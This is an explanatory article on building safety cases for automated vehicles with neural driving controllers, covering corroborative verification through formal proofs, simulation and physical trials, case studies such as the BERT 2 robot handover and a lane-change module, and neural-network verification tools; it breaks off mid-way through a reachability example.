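# Combining formal proofs, simulation checks and road trials in safety cases for neural driving controllers

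## What a driving safety case is and what a neural controller changes

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of automated vehicles write them because no single test can settle whether a car may drive itself. A car can meet more situations than anyone could test on the road, and many are too dangerous to stage. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, and one research method uses mathematical proof, simulation runs that software checks against written rules, and physical trials. The proof requires a precise model of how the vehicle makes decisions, which engineers can supply fairly easily when they wrote the decision rules themselves. In many current vehicles, however, a trained neural network plans the path or steers, without decision rules written by engineers.

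The safety case is older than automated driving, and definitions of it vary little. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), an announcement from the American standards body UL Standards & Engagement, describes it as a structured argument that a product is safe "for a particular application in a specified environment". A safety case for a shuttle on a dry campus road therefore does not show that the same shuttle is safe on a motorway in snow.

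### A small example: keeping the lane in fog

Suppose a developer claims that a car keeps its lane in fog. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, and their figures can fill in such a case. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, mirrors included, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m of room on each side. The car travels at a constant 20 mph, and the network controls only the steering. The claim then breaks down into smaller ones:

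| Sub-claim | Evidence that could carry it |
|---|---|
| A car whose centre stays within 0.668 m of the lane's centre has no part outside the lane | Measurements of the car and the lane |
| In clear weather the network keeps the car close to the centre | Simulated laps, then laps on a real road |
| A lasting steering error below about 0.84 degrees does not use up the 0.668 m | A calculation from vehicle dynamics |
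| Fog of any strength up to an agreed limit shifts the steering by less than 0.84 degrees | A proof over the whole range of strengths, or laps at chosen strengths |
| Simulated fog affects the network as real fog does | Trials with the physical car |
| The car detects fog beyond the limit and stops safely | Simulated runs and trials |
| A failed camera or steering motor does not take the car out of its lane | Fault analysis, and tests with deliberately broken parts |

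The argument is the reasoning that leads from the rows to the claim at the top, and it can fail even when every row looks sound. The 0.84-degree limit on steering error, for example, depends on assumptions about how the car drives. A steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by roughly v²T²Δδ / 2L. Ghalan and colleagues set this distance equal to the 0.668 m of room and solved for Δδ. They estimated T, the time for which an error persists before the car corrects it or leaves its lane, by fitting it to driving on one simulated highway. The calculation also assumes that the car starts centred, so any wandering in clear weather reduces the 0.668 m. Because the sideways distance grows with the square of speed, a car at 40 mph could tolerate only a quarter as much steering error, about 0.21 degrees, if T stayed the same.

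### The operational design domain and three kinds of evidence

The operational design domain consists of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. It determines how much a safety case has to cover. In the fog example, it would include the type of road, the speed of 20 mph and the densest permitted fog. Road type and road geometry are basic attributes in ISO 34503, a standard vocabulary for describing such domains, so Ghalan and colleagues counted their simulated highway and their simulated urban road as two domains. They trained separate networks for each road, and the urban networks needed larger input images to pass their driving tests.

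Three kinds of evidence recur in what follows.

- A proof delivers a statement that holds for every case in a defined set, though only for a mathematical model of the system. Engineers call the activity formal verification.
- A simulated run delivers a record of what the driving software did in one constructed situation, which a program can check against an assertion, meaning a driving requirement in a form that software can test.
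- A road trial delivers observations of the physical vehicle in the situations that testers staged or that traffic happened to produce.

Formal proofs, simulation and road trials each have a weakness that another partly makes up for. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car-parts supplier Robert Bosch, wrote that formal techniques can analyse an entire input space but need very precise criteria and typically do not scale to large or vague input spaces. Simulation gives testers control and repeatability, but its results are weak evidence until someone has compared the simulator with reality. This is one reason Burton concluded that some vehicle tests will always be necessary.

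### Four standards and what each is for

Four documents come up often in this field, three from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one from UL. All four apply to the fog example, at different points.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction, such as a camera going dead in fog. ISO describes the current edition as a framework that companies build into their own development process. The original edition (ISO, 2011) expressly excluded nominal performance, or how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

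ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that are dangerous even when every part works. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the system's specification or performance. For example, the standard applies if the camera and computer are both healthy but the network steers off the road because fog has washed out the lane markings.

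ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including trained models. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it gives no procedure for verifying a steering network.

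UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets out how to build and evaluate the whole safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It prescribes no particular technology, and developers may assess their own conformance or bring in outside assessors.

Neural networks fit all four awkwardly. ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the end-to-end networks that drive best are also the ones whose failure modes are hardest to list. ISO has marked ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

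### Rules that engineers wrote and behaviour that training fixed

The steering experiment contains both kinds of controller. Ghalan and colleagues produced their training data with pure pursuit, a classical steering method that aims the car at a point some distance ahead on a known path. It can be written in a line or two of geometry, so an engineer can read it, see what it does when the path bends, and write a model of it for a proof tool. If the car cuts corners, the engineer can find the term responsible and change it.

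The networks learned to imitate that method from images. The smallest takes in a three-colour picture of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, and uses 5,152 simple computing units to produce one steering value. The largest has 101,888 units. Such a network is a neural controller, a trained neural network whose output steers, brakes or plans the path of a vehicle. Its developers can inspect every weight, but the weights contain no explicit rule such as "follow the left marking if the right one is hidden". Training determined the behaviour, and the developers influenced it by choosing the examples, the size of the network and the training procedure.

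They first tried to represent fog with a textbook formula for how haze dims and whitens a scene, but later abandoned it. The formula reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 over the road area (1 would be a perfect match), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Two pictures that look alike to a person can produce different steering, so an engineer cannot predict the network's response by looking at the scene.

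Developers accept this loss of legibility because good driving proved hard to capture in hand-written rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, the head of AI at Tesla, who said that explicit modules had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said in the same article that nobody can list a set of variables that suffices for good driving. If they are right, the readable controller was easier to prove things about partly because it left out much of what driving requires.

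### Perception, planning and end-to-end driving

How much this difficulty affects a safety case depends on the network's role in the driving system. In some vehicles, networks only detect pedestrians, cars and the colour of traffic lights, and hand-written code chooses the path. These networks are not neural controllers in the sense used here. The developer can still prove properties of the planning code by assuming that the networks' outputs are correct, but must support that assumption by other means.

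A planning network takes over the choice of path. If its inputs are still quantities with a plain meaning, such as the distance and speed of the car ahead, a developer can at least state which cases a proof should cover, for example every gap from 10 to 40 metres.

In end-to-end driving, one trained model maps sensor data to a path or to steering and speed commands. Even defining the set of inputs is hard for such a model. For example, "all images of this road in fog" has no obvious mathematical description. Ghalan and colleagues observe that if every pixel can vary enough to include a night-time picture, the set also includes images that no camera could form.

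People in the industry use "end-to-end" in two ways, which causes confusion. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, whom Understanding AI also quotes, points out that the term properly describes a way of training, in which error signals flow back through the entire network, and that a network trained this way can still have separate modules. The two uses explain why Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts Waymo with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which it lists as developers of end-to-end systems, while Understanding AI reports that Waymo trains its model end to end, as its rivals do.

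Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, another that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that turns their output into trajectories. Training signals pass through all three components, but the model also produces explicit objects and road layouts that engineers can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer, also AI-based, tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The most heavily used driverless fleet described in these sources therefore runs on a neural controller with a separate layer that checks its output. Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard, though Axios notes that a high standard also protects Waymo's head start.

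Designs closer to pure end-to-end driving are also on the road, mostly with a person watching. Tesla dropped its older modular code some years ago. A self-published column by 奶茶全糖去冰 (2026), *特斯拉的FSD完全自动驾驶技术目前发展到什么阶段了？*, puts that code at more than 300,000 lines and notes that the system sold to consumers still counts as driver assistance. Tesla has gone beyond driver assistance in Texas. 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘* reports that the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026, and that Tesla had registered 476 robotaxis in the state by 22 September.

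Wayve, a British company that says it builds on end-to-end AI (Wayve, 2026), began carrying Uber passengers in London in the same month. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that a licensed driver stays at the wheel and that the transport authority approved at most 15 cars for a one-year trial. Wayve's system is due in production Mercedes-Benz cars within two years, according to Lambert's (2026) *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*.

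Mixed designs may be the most common among developers. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report in 日経ビジネス電子版 on an industry meeting, says a PwC consultant there called the combination of rule-based safety constraints with end-to-end AI the mainstream of development. Nvidia presented a system in which a classical program and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks one. The Japanese start-up Turing, by contrast, showed a test minivan in which a single model handles everything from camera images to control. These companies were describing their own products and markets, and Understanding AI suspects that some firms play down the modules in their systems because investors like a simple story. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but little information about it is public.

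### The question, and what would count as support

Whether "automotive practice" can support a safety case for a neural controller depends on whether the term means a research method or what regulators require. Only the research method centres on formal proof. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes this method, in which proofs, simulations and physical experiments check one another. The paper applies it to a robot that hands an object to a person, so using it for cars is an extension. Regulators require testing before they approve a vehicle, under national rules and United Nations regulations. Ghalan and colleagues describe the prevailing industrial approach as a cycle of testing and patching whose results operators assemble into a safety case, and they write that automotive validation has barely begun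 to adopt proofs about networks. A carmaker can therefore follow accepted practice in the regulatory sense without proving anything about its network.

The question is whether proofs, simulated runs and road trials can together justify the claim that a vehicle with a neural controller is acceptably safe. That claim must cover the whole vehicle in its whole operational design domain. Burton similarly describes the aim as a convincing argument that the car meets safe driving principles under all foreseeable circumstances within its scope of operation, as far as is reasonably practicable. This standard is demanding but not impossible, because it allows some risk to remain.

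If a proof, a simulation and a road trial all show that a car holds its lane on one foggy bend, that is good evidence about that bend, but not about the whole operational design domain. Proofs about neural networks usually hold only near given inputs, from given starting states or for a limited time. Ghalan and colleagues left both intersections on their urban road out of every measurement, and they excluded rain because the simulator renders it with a random element that their method could not represent. A developer whose operational design domain includes wet junctions would need further evidence about them and an argument connecting it to the rest of the evidence.

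## How proofs, simulations and trials are meant to check one another

Webster and colleagues call their method corroborative verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The method applies several techniques to the same requirement and compares the results. This lets each technique fill gaps in the others and also guards against mistakes in the techniques themselves. People write the models and requirements by hand, and a proof about a wrong model looks the same as a proof about a correct one until another result contradicts it.

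### Three levels of modelling

Each technique needs a model of the system and a model of the requirement.

| Technique | Model of the system | Model of the requirement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A discrete mathematical description of high-level behaviour | Formulas in a temporal logic | Every possible run of the model |
| Simulation-based testing | A simulator that can run the robot's real code | Assertions | A sample, often hundreds of runs |
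| Experiments | The physical robot in a test rig | Requirements in ordinary language | A small sample |

Coverage falls and realism rises from the top of the table to the bottom. In the handover study, a model checker (a program that explores every possible run of a formal model) took about 40 seconds to build the final model of 15,623 states and well under a second to compute its success rate. One simulated handover took 69 seconds on average, and no number of simulations would have covered every case. A trial with people needs volunteers, equipment and ethical approval. But the formal model contained no distances or speeds, so it could not be used to check the requirement that the robot's hand stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of a person. Webster and colleagues left that requirement to the simulator and the trials.

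Requirements also change between levels. Ordinary language can express almost any requirement, including user satisfaction, but two engineers may read it differently. A formula in temporal logic, which describes what must always or eventually happen, has one exact meaning, which an engineer has to choose. For example, Webster and colleagues treated the object as handed over once the modelled robot had released it successfully, but they point out that a real person might still drop it a moment later.

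### After a disagreement

The method prescribes no order for the techniques, because each result can change what is worth doing next. Suppose a model checker finds that a robot can release an object too early. The design may be wrong, or an engineer may have made a mistake in modelling the robot or writing the formula. Before changing anything, the engineer can test the same requirement in the simulator. If the simulated robot also releases the object too early, the design is the most likely cause. If it never does, the engineer can recheck the formal model, though the simulator may have missed the case.

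Webster and colleagues list three possible causes of a conflict: an inaccurate model of the system, an inaccurate model of the requirement, and the tools, which approximate numbers and contain bugs. Engineers find the cause, correct it, apply the correction to the other levels and rerun the checks. Software can automate a similar loop when both the coarse and the detailed model are formal, but people have to judge what to change when one of the "models" is a physical robot.

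The loop may also end without agreement because money, computing power or volunteers run out. Webster and colleagues suggest falling back on a weaker claim that all the results support. If three techniques put reliability at 92%, 93% and 98%, they all support the claim that it is at least 92%. However, all three estimates could be too high for the same reason, so the true reliability could still be below 92%.

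### The robot handover

The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and is part of a test rig at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Webster and colleagues studied one step of a task in which the robot and a person assemble a table. BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person signals that they are ready too, looks at the object and pulls gently. BERT 2 lets go only if its sensors detect, within a time limit, that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in the version for a hypothetical factory, and at least 60% in the version for a research laboratory.

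The first formal model assumed that the person always does the right thing and that the sensors read correctly 95% of the time, a figure the researchers had guessed. The model checker computed a success rate of 99.9995%. The rate is high because the modelled robot keeps taking readings until it times out after 100 seconds, and the model included no other way to fail. The probability that all three readings in a set are correct is 0.95³, or about 0.857. If the errors are independent, six sets in a row will all contain an error about once in 119,000 handovers.

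The simulator ran the robot's real control code against a simulated head and hand. In early runs, the object fell from the robot's grip, which the researchers had not considered. Their assertion would have missed any drop that happened before the sensors reported that the person was ready, because it only started checking then. They rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the object, and 80 of 100 simulations succeeded. The formal model in effect had a grip failure rate of zero, while the rate in simulation was 20%.

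Neither figure was right. The physical robot grasped and carried the object 100 times with nobody there to receive it, and its grip failed 3 times. Ten volunteers, eight of them with a background in robotics, then took ten handovers each, after practising until they had managed three in a row. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded, with individual scores between 6 and 10. Based on video and sensor logs, 2 of the failures were attributed to the grip and 7 to pulls too gentle for the robot to detect. In the other 3, the motion-tracking system lost track of the object and so gave a wrong reading of whether the hand was on it.

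The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match. They replaced placeholder values for weight, materials and joint limits with realistic ones, made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the failure rate looked right. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded. One run produced no verdict because the control code crashed when it could not reach the motion-planning software in time, an error nobody had written code to handle.

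The formal model took longer to reconcile with the other results. Its success rate was still 99.9995% after measured sensor error rates replaced the guesses. The discrepancy arose because the researchers had counted faults per handover, whereas the model drew a new random error at every reading, which gave the robot many chances to recover. When they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the 2% rate of grip failures reduced it to 88.2%, and including the software crash reduced it to 88.0%. All three levels now supported the same conclusion, that BERT 2 met the 60% requirement but not the 95% one.

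### How much the final agreement is worth

Rates of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% look like three independent measurements of one quantity, but the faults behind them have a common origin:

| | Trials with people | Simulator after tuning | Final formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip failure | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.0%, from the trials |
| Pull not registered | 7.1% | 6.5% | 7.1%, from the trials |
| Hand position misjudged | 3.1% | 4.2% | 3.1%, from the trials |
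| Software crash | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2%, from the simulator |
| Successful handovers | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The formal model's final result is very nearly the product of four numbers the researchers entered (0.929 × 0.969 × 0.980 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880). Three of them came from the same trials the model was then supposed to corroborate, so agreement was almost guaranteed unless the modelling contained a mistake. The simulator's result was slightly less constrained, because the researchers tuned the rates of individual faults and not the total. It produced too few grip failures and missed pulls but too many misjudged hands, and these errors partly cancelled. Webster and colleagues concede that the match on the overall rate makes the simulator look somewhat more accurate than it is. They also criticise studies that run both proofs and tests on a single formal model, because any mistake in the model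 then affects both. Fitting two models to one set of trials creates a milder form of the same dependence.

The results also agree much more closely than the trials can support. By a standard approximation, 88 successes in 100 independent attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Both verdicts still hold, since 60% and 95% lie outside that range, but the trials alone would have been enough to reach them. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that the corroboration adds confidence that the rate is correct.

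The better argument for the method is that it exposed faults. Before the trials began, simulation showed that the robot could drop the object, and a crash that had not occurred in 100 trials appeared in 500 simulation runs. The heavy computing load during simulation may have caused the crash, but the researchers reasonably assumed that it could also happen on the robot. A separate requirement limited the robot's speed at the start, and BERT 2 broke it in 63 of 500 simulations and 20 of 98 trials. (The paper's text gives 78 of 98, but its results table lists 78 as the number of passes.) Webster and colleagues recommended limiting the robot's speed when it resets.

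Another requirement shows that two favourable results can provide very little evidence, so a safety case cannot simply count them. BERT 2 must not hand over the object if the person is not ready. The formal model gave a probability of 1 that this requirement would be met, and the simulator recorded 53 passes and no failures. But in the model the person was always ready, and the researchers had set the rate at which sensors wrongly report readiness to zero because the trials had shown no such errors. The trials could not have shown any, since every volunteer was ready every time. The simulator's assertion defined "ready" as "the sensors report ready", so it could not detect a sensor that was wrong. Webster and colleagues noticed the gap in the trials and the flaw in the assertion, and they did not claim corroboration for this requirement.

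### The automotive version and two meanings of corroboration

Schwammberger and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, extended the idea to automated vehicles. They call it a vision paper, meaning that it sketches a method rather than reporting a finished application. Its proofs use a spatial traffic logic, which describes how cars occupy space on the road. Such a logic can express "no two cars ever occupy the same stretch of lane" as a formula, and a rule about giving way as a condition on which stretches are free. Each proof covers a single property of the software agent that makes the driving decisions. The method then checks simulations against assertions, and the paper leaves physical testing to later work.

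The simulations concentrate on situations at the limits of what the proofs assume. Suppose a proof that one car never pulls out in front of another assumes that the first car's sensors report every vehicle within 80 metres. Random simulated traffic would mostly confirm what the proof already covers. Simulations that place a fast car at 79 metres and then at 81, or hide one behind a lorry at 60, are more informative because the proof guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. They show how much the car's safety depends on that assumption.

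Schwammberger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of corroboration. In the handover study, it meant that several techniques gave the same answer, which increased confidence in that answer. The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that no number of favourable observations can prove a general theory, and that a theory is corroborated when it survives serious attempts to refute it. On this view, a simulation supports a proof only if its results could have contradicted the proof.

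If corroboration means agreement, the BERT 2 study succeeded, because its three final results were within 0.2 percentage points. By Popper's standard, the valuable result came much earlier, when the simulator refuted the 99.9995% figure. The final match counts for little by that standard, because the researchers had adjusted both models until they fitted. A stricter test would have been to fix the models, predict the success rate for ten new volunteers, perhaps without robotics training, and then run the trials.

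Popper's standard also has drawbacks for a safety case. A weak search for failures can find none, so a developer has to show how rigorous the search was. Popper also denied that corroboration measures how probable a theory is, but the claim that a car is acceptably safe usually involves a rate of harm. Even if the car passes a thousand adversarial simulations, the developer cannot calculate that rate without knowing how often the simulated situations occur on real roads.

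Fremont, Kim and colleagues had already moved from simulation to a physical vehicle in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They wrote scenarios and safety properties in a formal language, generated test cases in simulation, selected some of them for a test track and analysed the recordings. They aimed the method especially at vehicles with advanced AI components. Its formal part specifies the tests but proves nothing about the vehicle, so the method supplies only the lower two levels, simulation and physical testing, and the link between them.

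### Where the method fits well: lane-change software

Conventional driving software has much of what the method needs. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) examined a lane-change module that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing. A planner sends the module one of three requests (change left, change right or no request), and the module tracks the manoeuvre's progress. An earlier study had found that the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues tried three formal tools on a stricter form of the requirement, that a lane change must always go to the side indicated.

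For the first tool, Supremica, the researchers translated the code by hand into a state machine with 76 locations and 20 variables. They expressed the requirement as a trap state, which the machine enters and cannot leave if the indicated side differs from the actual side when a lane change ends. The combined model had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica searched it in less than a second and found a sequence of 43 events that leads to the trap. The second tool, TLA+, found the same violation from a separate translation of about 250 lines. The third, SPARK, works on source code, so the researchers rewrote the module in the programming language Ada. SPARK reported that some conditions might fail, but this did not settle whether the code was wrong or the conditions needed strengthening.

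An attempted proof failed and produced a concrete counterexample. Selvaraj's doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (2022), reports that reviews and simulation then confirmed a real bug in the software, so the counterexample was not an artefact of the model. This is a useful case of corroboration in Popper's sense. The engineers could trace the counterexample through code they had written themselves.

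In the same work, Selvaraj and colleagues warn that these formalisms may not suit the path planner, the low-level controller or the sensing, where quantities vary continuously and behaviour is partly random. Translation by hand can also introduce errors. Selvaraj and others later tried to extract a model from the lane-change code automatically. One learning algorithm failed, but another succeeded after the researchers simplified the code's variables. That simplification made the original requirement hard to express.

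For braking and acceleration, Selvaraj used a logic that handles continuous motion. He found that a faulty controller can be proved safe even when the proof contains no logical errors. In one of his examples, the controller never brakes, but the proof succeeds because the modelled surroundings always move obstacles out of its way. In another kind of error, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the controller would have to act. The thesis gives conditions that rule out both errors. Simulation offers a separate check, provided that the simulator is not built on the same assumptions. For example, simulating a pedestrian who stays in the vehicle's path would reveal that the first controller never brakes.

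*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a proof enters a safety case. In its example, the proof would show that a car never hits a pedestrian as long as four assumptions hold: the sensing error stays within a bound, the planner brakes fully when its safety condition fails, the car decelerates nearly as much as the planner requests, and pedestrians do not exceed a given speed. The first three become requirements on the sensing, planning and actuation components, each with an allowed probability of violation. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian hazard once in 1,000 hours and society tolerates one impact below 10 km/h in 100,000 hours. At most 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%, of those hazards may end in such an impact, so the three components' probabilities of violation must total no more than 1%.

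Engineers can check much of the sensing requirement on recorded data without the rest of the car. They can also test the brakes separately from the other components, but only with the car's own motion in the loop. Krook and colleagues provide no evidence for the assumption about pedestrians, and they say that a developer must validate it for the roads in question. Simulation cannot do this, because the programmer decides how fast simulated pedestrians move, so someone has to observe real ones.

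Few developers seem to work this way. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 34 respondents reported how they had checked autonomous functions during development, and each could name several methods. Simulation-based testing was the most common at 20%, and automated model analysis was the least common at 3%. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers most often leave out the upper level of the corroborative method.

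### What the method presupposes

The handover robot and the lane-change module have several features in common that a neural controller may lack:

- **A compact model of the decisions.** About 300 lines described the handover, and about 250 described the lane-change logic. A trained network is already an exact mathematical object, so nobody has to translate it by hand, but it offers no obvious short version that keeps the relevant behaviour.
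- **Requirements in terms that every level shares.** "Indicated side" and "actual side" were variables in the code, conditions in the proof and visible events in a simulation. An end-to-end network takes in pixels and may have no identifiable variable for the neighbouring lane.
- **Assumptions with meaningful edges.** An engineer can simulate a car just beyond the assumed sensor range. If a proof covers small changes to the brightness of each pixel, it is much less clear which weather or which road lies just outside it.
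- **Disagreements that lead to a repair.** Each conflict in the handover study had a cause that someone could find and correct, such as a missing grip failure or a misread error rate. When a simulation contradicts expectations about a network, developers may know only that the steering was wrong. Retraining may cure that case, but it changes the weights, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply and earlier tests describe a controller that has changed.
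- **Failures of a few recognisable kinds.** Webster and colleagues could explain all 12 failed handovers with three faults and attach a rate to each. That is harder for a network whose mistakes do not fall into such groups.

A design with a learned planner can avoid some of these demands. Selvaraj models the ordinary driving function as a component that may request any acceleration within fixed limits, and proves that the whole decision system, which includes a separate safety controller, is safe. The proof holds whether engineers wrote the ordinary function or trained it, because it assumes nothing about how that function selects an acceleration. It does not show how well the network drives, and Selvaraj described verifying learning-based algorithms themselves as an open problem.

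## What can be proved about a neural controller

Selvaraj's proof treated the learned planner as a component that might request anything. A proof about the network itself starts from its weights. Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function f, and a developer can ask whether the output f(x) stays in a set Y for every input x in a set X:

∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

For the car in fog, the input set X could contain every image of one stretch of road at any permitted fog strength, and the output set Y could contain every steering angle within 0.84 degrees of the clear-weather angle. How useful such a proof is to a safety case depends on how well X describes the images the camera will produce and how well Y describes safe driving.

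### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Up to x = 1, the unit ReLU(x − 1) is off, so y = x. Beyond x = 1, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output's true range is therefore 0 to 1.

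Nobody can work this out by inspection for a network with thousands of units. Verification tools instead use bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the layers to compute a range that must contain the output. The simplest version uses plain intervals. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range contains the true one but is three times as wide. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in one unit and 2 in the other, which interval arithmetic allows because it does not track that both units receive the same x.

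Splitting the input range at x = 1 helps, but plain intervals still give an output range of 0 to 2 on the upper half. The tool also needs to carry formulas in x through the layers. It then obtains y = x for inputs from 0 to 1, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1 for inputs from 1 to 2. Together, the two halves give an output range of exactly 0 to 1.

Linear formulas can also help without a split. When a unit may be on or off, the tool encloses its bent graph between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) lies between α(x − 1) and x/2, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line gives y ≥ x − x/2 ≥ 0, and the lower line gives y ≤ x − α(x − 1) ≤ 2 − α. Setting α to 0 gives the loose upper bound 2, and setting it to 1 gives the exact bound 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning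 tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes and splits the problem when slopes alone are not enough.

Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The network satisfies it, but plain intervals cannot prove this because they allow values up to 2. If the requirement is y ≤ 0.9, the network violates it at x = 1, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. A verifier can therefore return three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists as proved, counterexample found and inconclusive. An inconclusive answer may mean only that the bounds were too loose or that time ran out.

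*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. If a tester declares a network safe whenever a search finds no failure, the method is complete but accepts some unsafe networks, which is why a safety case needs soundness first.

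### Complete methods and why they can be slow

An exact answer is always possible in principle. Once a tool fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard linear programming can answer the query for that case. The difficulty is the number of cases, since 300 undecided units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues avoided most of these cases. Their method extends the simplex algorithm, which solves linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when these repairs fail. They tested the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which issues turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course. Its 45 networks each have 300 units and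 five inputs, such as the other aircraft's position and speed. Some of their checks took seconds, some took days and some never finished.

No known search method removes the worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A single unit can represent that clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it holds. Further units can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that decides whether the resulting network can output "no false clauses" therefore also solves the 3-SAT problem.

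Typical cases, however, are easier than the worst case. One set of queries in the 2026 competition consists of 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and the four best tools on that set solved all of them.

### What current tools can settle

VNN-COMP gives each tool the same networks, the same requirements and a time limit for each query. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds, and many took about two. The results for image networks vary much more:

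| Network | Size | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 queries proved |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | 66 of 72 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 refuted, none proved |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | 123 of 200 proved |
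| Classifiers from training that favours proofs | Six convolutional networks | 38 of 60 settled |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The set of inputs matters at least as much. Some of the VGG16 queries let only one pixel vary, while others vary all 150,528 colour values. The training method matters too. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the queries in the table's last row, had trained classifiers to keep the bounds on their outputs tight. One sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It gets 57% of test images right, but a proof that the answer stays the same under any change of up to 8/255 in each colour value succeeds for only 35%. With a limit of 2/255, a similar network gets 84% right and has proofs for 66%. A carmaker that trains for provability may therefore give up some ordinary performance.

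The vision transformers also show how hard it can be to judge the tools. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the overall winner reported 123. But the designers had removed nearly every query for which they could find a counterexample, so this set would rarely expose a false proof.

### From one output to a moving car

These queries mostly concern a single pass through a network. A car's controller acts many times a second, and each action changes its next input. Reachability analysis accounts for this by computing a set that contains every state the controlled vehicle can reach from given starting states.

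Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four reachability tools on 12 control problems. One problem is adaptive cruise control, in which a network with five layers of 20 units sets the car's acceleration. The analysis goes through five steps:

1. **State set.** The car starts 10 to 11 m along the road at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The car ahead is at 90 to 110 m, travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s and starts to brake at about 2 m/s².
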